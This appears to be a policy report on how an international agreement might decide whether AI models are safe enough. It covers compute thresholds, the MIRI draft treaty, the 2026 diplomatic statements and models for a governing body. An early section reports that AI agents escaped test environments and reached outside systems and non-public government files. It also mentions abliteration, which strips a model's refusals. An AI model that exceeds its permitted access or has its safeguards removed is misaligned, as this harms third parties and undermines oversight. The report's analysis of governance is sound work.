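# Who Decides Whether an AI Model Is Safe Enough Under an International Agreement, and by What Process

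## What has to be decided, and where things stand

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to decide which models developers may build and which they may release. In the simplest case, a company in a member state applies for the permission that the treaty requires to start a very large training run, and an official or committee must answer yes or no before anyone has seen what the finished model can do. No treaty of this kind is in force, but in September 2026 some twenty governments asked the members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could take on part of this work.

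A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. The developer uses thousands of chips to run a program that processes huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers, known as weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the final weights and enough chips can run the model.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of that rate. The run then takes 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This measure appeals to treaty drafters because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, without examining the model itself. However, the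 amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A frontier model, by contrast, is one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether a model can break into a mock company network, or whether it cheats on a task when given an easy chance. The results alone do not show that a model is safe. Someone has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer might claim that its chatbot will not give serious help to hackers, and support the claim with the model's failed break-ins during testing, filters that block suspicious requests and staff who watch for abuse. A reviewer can then challenge each part of that support.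 The setting matters because the developer could no longer rely on the filters or the staff if it released the model's weights to the public.

Verification means checking that parties did what they declared or promised. Certification is a formal decision that a run, a model, a developer or a country meets a stated safety standard. Inspectors could confirm that a company used exactly the chips it declared, for exactly as long as it declared, and the resulting model could still be dangerous. A company could also build a harmless model while breaking every reporting rule. A treaty that sets a fixed ceiling on the size of training runs can rely on verification alone. If it allows exceptions for runs or models that are "safe enough", somebody has to certify them. That body could make a false approval, which lets through something unsafe, or a false refusal, which blocks something safe.

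### The decisions inside "safe enough"

A body deciding whether an AI model is "safe enough" would in practice have to make at least six judgements, at different times and about different things.

| Decision | What the body can examine | Whether it can undo a false approval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The plan, the site's security, the developer's record, earlier and smaller models | Usually, by stopping the run |
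| Continuing a run | A partly trained model | Usually, by halting the run and locking away the weights |
| Using the model inside the company | A trained model, often before its safeguards are complete | In part; the model may already have acted on outside systems |
| Releasing the model as a service | The model together with its filters and monitoring | In part; the developer can cut off access but cannot reverse harm |
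| Publishing the weights | The model, including versions with the safeguards removed | No |
| Lifting a general ban | The state of safety science and of verification | Only by imposing the ban again |

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, although public debate tends to focus on release itself. In July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists this case with two others. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics, and systems that Anthropic was evaluating reached third parties' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. All three incidents happened during testing, before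 the systems reached customers, so a treaty that required approval only for release would not have covered them.

The 2026 cases also weaken the argument for making the first decisions lenient, because that argument assumes a model is harmless until release. The argument is that later checks will catch a bad model, and that wrongly refusing a model loses any benefits it would have brought.

A developer that offers a model as a service runs it on machines it controls, so it can still switch the model off after release. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so, as Biometric Update recounts, it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The order affected far more people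 than it targeted, and it remained unclear what evidence supported it and how anyone could have it reviewed. Still, the case shows that a government can interrupt access to a model that has already been released. This is not possible once a model's weights are published, because the developer cannot recall copies already on other people's machines.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter them. One technique, abliteration, edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. A safety case for publishing the weights therefore cannot rely on refusals, because any competent user could remove them.

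A single approval may not stay valid, even for a model that remains on the developer's servers. In a November paper summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a risk rating should cover the model as the developer will deploy it, and that assessors should revisit the rating after updates or safeguard failures. Fusco does not propose a licensing regime, but the argument also applies to one. If a company adds internet access or new tools to an approved model, the deployed model is no longer the one that was assessed.

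Lifting a ban is a different kind of decision, because there may be no single applicant and no particular model to test. The body would have to judge whether the methods for making such systems safe have matured, and whether states could still detect cheating after relaxing the rule.

### The September Call and the Paris Declaration

As of December 2026, no international body has the power to approve or refuse any of these things, and the year's diplomatic texts do not create one.

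The most direct appeal came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. It asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

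That last phrase is the closest the Call comes to describing a deciding body, but the Call does not specify who would apply the standards to a particular model or what the states could order once convened. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (A News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That comparison also suggests a body that would not itself approve models, since IAEA inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material, while national regulators license the reactors.

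The Call is also not binding. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), notes that it establishes no agency, specifies no technical thresholds and creates no mandatory testing regime. It also does not openly propose slowing development, as The Straits Times observed in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Its supporters could fairly reply that a vaguer text gathers more signatures, and that creating an institution has to start with a mandate to explore the idea. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its wording on a new institution, as Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

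Press counts of the signatories conflict. The official launch list has 22 names: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, with Finland represented twice, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By 25 September the Turkish-language outlet Perspektif, in *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), reported 26 countries. The statement stayed open for endorsement, so late signatures probably explain some of the growth, but the launch list is safer to cite. The absentees matter more than the exact total, because the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign. Britain and France were also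 missing from the launch list.

Britain and France did join a second text, which leaders and company heads signed in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency released it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's fuller version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. (Here too a press account differs. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives six states and ten companies.) The US and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

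The Paris text covers earlier stages of a model's life than the September Call does. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". They acknowledge both the danger of abliteration and the importance of keeping the benefits of open-weight development. They also promise to disclose capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a qualification that leaves them considerable discretion.

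The declaration fairly clearly leaves the decision to national authorities. The signatories commit to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. Internationally, they promise comparable evaluation methods, a shared public repository and better exchange of incident reports. If one signatory's regulator accepted a model, the text provides for no second decision, even if another signatory's evaluators thought the model dangerous.

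### Washington and Beijing

Any agreement that covered most frontier training runs would need to include the United States and China, and the two governments have been talking on a separate and narrower track. During Xi Jinping's state visit of 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The difference is one of vocabulary, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In the technical literature, superintelligence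 means AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, and even the incident channel needs groundwork before it can function. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on severe physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. In both cases, the governments would be using the channel to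 report incidents that had already happened. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The understanding places no condition on how anyone trains or tests a model, so a military could comply with it while relying on a system that no outsider had examined.

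The two leaders emphasized different things about civilian AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation and would work on it together. The White House had not published its own readout when CNA wrote the article. Neither report mentions a common safety standard, a threshold for reporting incidents or a body that could block a model's release.

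Trump's two remarks are compatible if he means national rules that the two governments coordinate. That approach would rule out an international licensing body but allow something like the Paris arrangement. This is a generous reading of a few sentences to the press. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because Beijing sees infighting in Washington and does not know whom to talk to. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

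### The United Nations calendar

The UN General Assembly plans to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build political support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. An informal plenary is a discussion, and opening treaty negotiations would require a formal resolution.

Singapore has made the most concrete proposal for such a treaty, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, put forward on 26 September. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. He would start with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, because states do not trust one another enough for more. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators,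 has since endorsed the idea. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations.

Common standards would help a future deciding body, but, as Biometric Update points out, they cannot settle who must follow them, who inspects or what the penalty is for failure. Even Singapore's convention would leave open whether one country would have to recognise another's evaluation, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

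## Which training runs and models need approval

An approval regime has to sort training runs before anyone judges whether they are safe. Most proposals sort them by size, leaving small runs unrestricted and requiring supervision or permission for larger ones. Some drafts ban the largest runs.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and finds that the thresholds for supervision range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. The paper treats such a threshold as a first filter. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to carry more risk, but there are exceptions to both. The proposals also differ on what happens above the threshold. Tolga Bilge's draft, for example, would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban runs above 2.5 × 10^25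 FLOP unconditionally.

### The MIRI draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full treaty text that sorts training runs into free, supervised and forbidden categories. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. Their treaty would create a permanent technical body to supervise training and a council, initially made up of the United States and China, that could overrule the technical body.

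| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |

Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. Post-training adapts the result, for example by rewarding the model for solving problems. The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, so the lower threshold for a ban applies. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from running these public models, but they think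 a treaty could stop anyone from improving them substantially.

The thresholds are deliberately low. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross that threshold by accident. The ban at 10^24 FLOP is below what companies have already used. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. The 100-day run calculated at the start of this report would use 350 times as much compute as the ban allows. Arms control has precedents for setting limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

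Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also don't know at what size danger begins, so they set the ban below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods. They think a limit set too high could lead to extinction, while one set too low would deprive the world of some useful models. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely could accept this reasoning and still choose a higher limit.

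Under the draft, approval can depend on a run's training method and intended use as well as its size. In the supervised band, developers may use only methods on the technical body's approved list, so inspectors could refuse a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for using a new method. The technical body may also exempt particular uses, such as medical tools, self-driving cars and safety tests, along with anything else that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. A council member can veto an exemption. An exempt project could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or be presumed approved below that limit.

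The exemption clause needs firmer criteria. It has no test for when a medical model has become a general one, and a large model trained on medical records and scientific papers might acquire general abilities. Reading the clause narrowly would block useful medical models, but developers would have a reason to describe every large training run as medical research if it were read broadly.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. Its controls focus on training, and Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would need more invasive controls on use if someone had already trained a model capable of catastrophic harm. The break-ins of July 2026 fell far short of catastrophe, but they involved existing models, so a ban on new training would not have stopped them.

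### Higher lines in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act is milder, because developers need no permission to train models above its compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it classes such a model as posing systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer must notify the EU AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has. It can then argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk.

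Article 51 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also covers models below the 10^25 threshold if they have high measured capabilities or the European Commission designates them. The threshold is therefore a default that evidence can overturn in either direction. A treaty could borrow this arrangement, but a right of rebuttal is less useful before training, when a developer has only a forecast and no test results to submit.

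*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a US licensing agency modelled mainly on aircraft certification. Developers would need approval before starting a training run larger than 10^26 FLOP, and again before deploying the model. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025. The proposal doesn't ban any run for its size alone, and the agency could also examine runs slightly below the threshold or smaller runs with unfamiliar designs. No known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when the proposal was published.

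These rules would treat the same training run differently. A new run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the MIRI draft unless exempt. In the EU it would be lawful but subject to extra duties, and under *Certified Safe* it would normally need no approval.

There is also disagreement about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a 10^26 threshold that rises, so that it continues to cover only a few companies, each of which trains a frontier model once or twice a year. A rising threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has encountered before, or if a regulator can examine only a few models well. But if a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous no matter who trains it or when, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

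Drawing on work by Paul Scharre, *Certified Safe* estimates that training a model with the capabilities implied by its threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A regulator could face thousands of applicants if it lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, but raising it to keep the workload manageable would exempt them from approval. The paper suggests tiers of requirements, from simple reporting to full certification, but still calls the problem a deep challenge.

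The EU faces a version of this problem now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. One proposal that Ansari cites would raise it to 10^26.

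### How better methods weaken a fixed line

If training methods improve g-fold a year, then each year a developer needs 1/g as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. To hold capability constant, a treaty must therefore divide its limit by g^t after t years. The table applies this over three years to the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach the lowered limit, because the draft leaves groups of chips up to that size unmonitored.

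| Yearly improvement | Necessary cut after three years | New limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.4 days |

At 3-fold, the supervised band almost disappears, because the ban threshold falls to just under four times the monitoring threshold. At 6-fold, the ban threshold would have to fall below the monitoring threshold, so if the treaty kept its thresholds unchanged, a developer could train the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent without having to report the run.

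To keep the original two-year delay, the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100 at the 3-fold rate and 0.07 at the 6-fold rate. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so at the 6-fold rate the treaty would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

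The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time ran from about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. At the slowest of these rates, the computation needed would fall only about 6-fold over three years. A rate of 6-fold a year is slightly faster than the top of the range, so it is better treated as a stress test than as a central estimate. But the data ended in 2023, before much of the recent progress in post-training, and the past average may be a poor guide to the next three years.

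Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold by itself. After another jump of that size, a 1.4 × 10^23 run could match the capability of a 10^24 run, perhaps with little warning.

The MIRI draft therefore restricts the research that produces such gains. If the restriction worked perfectly, methods would stop improving and the thresholds could stay where they are. But even Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue, and there is no direct evidence on how far a ban could slow it.

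Developers can also often improve a model's answers after training by using more computation for inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A limit on training computation does not count this extra inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. On those figures, a model trained at the MIRI draft's ban line could match the capability of one trained at the *Certified Safe* trigger.

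### Other ways to choose what needs approval

An agreement could instead regulate dangerous capabilities directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each already defined capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A capability trigger could cover a small but dangerous model and exempt a large harmless one.

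However, testers can measure a capability only after some training. Inspectors could test checkpoints, which are saved versions of a partly trained model, but the treaty would still need another rule for choosing which runs to inspect. The test may also measure the wrong capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

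Because of these problems, some proposals combine the two measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses computation as the main trigger and capability tests to recalibrate it. The MIRI draft takes the same approach, since its technical body could test models from the supervised band and lower the thresholds if those models were more capable than expected. This seems the most practical role for capability tests at the first stage, because a regulator can learn from one generation of models before training starts on the next.

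A treaty could instead cover every developer above a certain revenue or total spending. Such a rule would be harder to evade by splitting a project into smaller runs or shifting spending from training to inference. Money is also easier to measure than danger. But the rule could miss a government laboratory with no revenue, or a small company that finds a cheap method before its larger rivals do. It would also cover harmless projects at rich companies, so it would need some further way to pick out the risky ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a related measure in SB 1047, a state bill that the governor vetoed, which set a threshold of $100 million for the cost of a training run. Like a FLOP threshold, a cost threshold exempts more capable models over time, because the same capability becomes cheaper.

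An agreement could also regulate types of research. The MIRI draft restricts work on better general training methods, on training spread across sites outside supervision, and on more efficient AI chips. Its technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. This addresses the source of the problem in the table above, and it could cover a new kind of AI that needs few chips. It is also the hardest trigger to apply, because experts may disagree about whether a new training technique for drug discovery would also improve a general model, whereas inspectors can simply count chips. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblowers, and they estimate the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Many more people have relevant skills, and a small group working on a different approach would be much harder to find.

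Incidents could also trigger a requirement for approval. After a serious break-in, for instance, a developer might need permission to keep training the model involved and others built the same way. Rival governments may find such a rule easier to accept because it responds to something that actually happened. But it would not prevent the first disaster, and it would give developers a reason to report fewer incidents. It would work better alongside a size threshold than in place of one.

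Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-affiliated think tank in Beijing, argued in September 2026 for graded levels of response instead of one fixed threshold. The case for grading is strong, because risk rises gradually, while under a single threshold two nearly identical runs can face completely different requirements. Grades would also let a regime combine the triggers above. A medium-sized run with familiar methods might need only a report, while a run of the same size using a new method, or following a serious incident, might need full approval. But every grade needs its own boundary, and states could dispute each one. A misplaced boundary would do less harm in a graded system, but someone would still have to set the boundaries and keep them up to date.

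### Who may move the line

The MIRI draft gives this job to the technical body, which proposes changes to the thresholds through its Director-General. Any member of the council can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and a single member can block approval.

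Thirty days is enough time for the council to debate an ordinary adjustment, because methods improving threefold a year improve by only about 9 per cent in a month. The emergency power matters when methods improve suddenly. If researchers discovered something comparable to the transformer, the Director-General could cut the limits the same day, and the two governments would have a month to agree on a permanent change.

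If the council failed to agree, the old limit would return. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it makes the treaty harder to relax under short-term pressure. That is an advantage, but the rule also lets one member block a necessary tightening. As long as methods keep improving, a limit that stays at 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models every year, so a deadlock would in effect relax the treaty.

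Other regimes review the threshold more often or give the decision to a different body. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, would have member states meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. The EU's AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for updating them automatically, and the delay Bertuzzi described shows that updates can be late even when they are required.

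A treaty could set a schedule that lowers the limit by default, for example 3-fold every year, unless the council agreed to keep it, so that deadlock would tighten the rules. But if a research ban slowed progress, the schedule would forbid runs that were no more dangerous than when they were allowed. The technical body could reduce that error by testing each year's supervised models and proposing a slower cut when their capabilities had barely changed.

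## Who would decide

Without a treaty, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough, and its home government can step in. The United States did so in June 2026 with its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the order relied on export controls and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the ban on Fable on 30 June after Anthropic changed its safeguards, and that the administration also appeared to compel OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol. In Mint's view, the United States had begun to license AI releases and seemed to be making up the rules as it went.

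Foreign governments had no say in an order that cut off their own citizens. Washington also lacks comparable control over Chinese developers. Mint considers their best models only months behind, and anyone can download most of them. A shared decision-making body could in principle fix both problems.

Proposals for such a body differ on who should vote and on what it should judge, which could be a training run, a finished model or a country's regulator. Most divide the work between politicians and experts. Mint gives the usual reason, which is that elected leaders should choose how much risk to tolerate but should not micromanage the process.

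### A council of the two leading powers

The MIRI draft gives political control to a council of the United States and China, which acts only when both agree. The council sets policy and budgets, approves challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of one party's site at another's request) and appoints the Director-General. The technical body's divisions track chips, check how they are used, evaluate models, collect intelligence from member states and control research. The council can also delegate tasks to the technical body.

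The council would rarely vote on a particular model. The technical body receives the developer's report, watches the run and can pause it if the findings are alarming. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, a run in the supervised band also needs the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each government could therefore stop the other's run without raising the matter in the council.

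Scher and colleagues defend the small membership by arguing that power over the agreement should match power over AI. The United States and China lead everyone else by a wide margin, so they would give up the most under a limit on training, and the limit would mean little if either refused it. Each also needs to watch the other most. Washington and Moscow similarly negotiated the Cold War START treaties between themselves to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft's rules on gathering equipment at declared sites and inspecting it there come from START I.

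Every other country would have to accept limits from a council on which it has no vote. A French developer with a supervised run would need the consent of American and Chinese officials, whose countries have companies that compete with it. The council might grow, but MIRI's summary says it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the two founders. The founders could agree to relax a limit for their own benefit, while other countries shared the risk.

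Other signatories may still request challenge inspections, and their representatives help staff the division that controls research. A supporter of the treaty could add that these countries are already exposed to whatever the United States and China build, without any inspections. That is a good reason for a small country to prefer the treaty to an unrestrained race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a treaty that would give the country a vote.

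The two governments also might not sign. President Trump opposes any binding AI regulation. Although the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even those votes would not produce a treaty, because Congress cannot make a president ratify one. MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly find it, perhaps after a near miss. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) starts from a less radical position but similarly argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become feasible only in a crisis. If so, an agreement that needs two signatures has a practical advantage over one that needs a conference of every state.

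MIRI does not expect the two governments to go straight to the full agreement either. It suggests they first begin tracking chips at home and promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits only after that. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but it does not cover advance notice of training.

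### An agency in which every party votes

MIRI's two-power council replaced the much broader design in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That draft appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its ban on large training runs uses the same numerical limits as the later draft, but a different group would apply them.

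The earlier draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. A conference of all parties, with one vote per country, meets at least once a year to set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect members of an executive council. Of the council's 15 seats, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) each have a permanent seat, and the conference fills the other ten by region for two-year terms. The executive council appoints a Director-General for four years, renewable once, to lead the permanent expert staff, which the draft calls the technical secretariat.

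The agency's staff handle individual applications. They can refuse a run in the supervised band if the applicant does not give them enough access to its data, and they can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The council votes on exemptions, such as one for a medical model above the ban threshold, but it can grant them only for activities carried out in ways that the Director-General considers safe.

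The case for such broad membership rests on the draft's view that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Every country with chips therefore matters, and countries are more likely to admit inspectors from an agency they help to run. The drafters point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. States would also have a strong reason to join, because those that stayed out would lose all access to advanced AI hardware. Only parties to the treaty may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

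The permanent members have seats but no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote the United States and China together on a matter both considered vital to their security. Neither seems likely to accept this. The permanent seats also reflect the outcome of the Second World War. Russia gets one, while India, Japan and South Korea have to stand for election.

A supporter can cite the OPCW as a similar arrangement that the great powers have accepted. Its executive council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, and no member has a veto. But the chemical weapons ban covered weapons whose military value the major powers had come to doubt, and which other weapons could replace. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology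 that lacked a ready substitute. Advanced AI could well be such a technology. That finding counts against the MIRI draft too, but the draft's two-power council at least lets each power block any decision it cannot accept.

The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they expect real governments would spread the contents of their text over several treaties. The text is most useful as a list of the offices a universal agency would need.

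Both MIRI designs also depend on inspectors being able to see what is happening, as nuclear inspectors do. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Nuclear inspectors track scarce physical material, while AI is software that people can copy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) partly answers this objection. It finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many AI agreements, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. It is most confident about rules for AI that runs in data centres. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are similarly optimistic. In their model, rules constrain the development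 and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, an agency could check whether a developer met its conditions, but someone would still need to decide which conditions make a model safe.

### Certifying countries instead of models

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than models. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators meet international minimum standards for overseeing AI. The national regulator would then license developers and decide whether particular models are safe enough.

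Member states would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to adopt both restrictions to earn its own certificate. Countries that stayed outside would then lose more trade with each new member.

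The main model for such an agreement is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes safety standards in annexes to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention. National authorities, not ICAO, certify aircraft, and other countries accept a certificate as long as the issuing authority's requirements meet the international minimum. ICAO audits how well each state supervises its industry, but it cannot ground an airline. Large markets do much of the enforcing. For example, if the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a foreign regulator falls short of ICAO standards, airlines from that country cannot open new routes to the United States.

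Several features of this system appeal to people who want an AI agreement soon. Inspectors would examine a few dozen governments instead of every large training run in the world. Developers would show their weights and trade secrets only to their own regulator, rather than to a rival power's officials. Governments could start with the regulators they already have.

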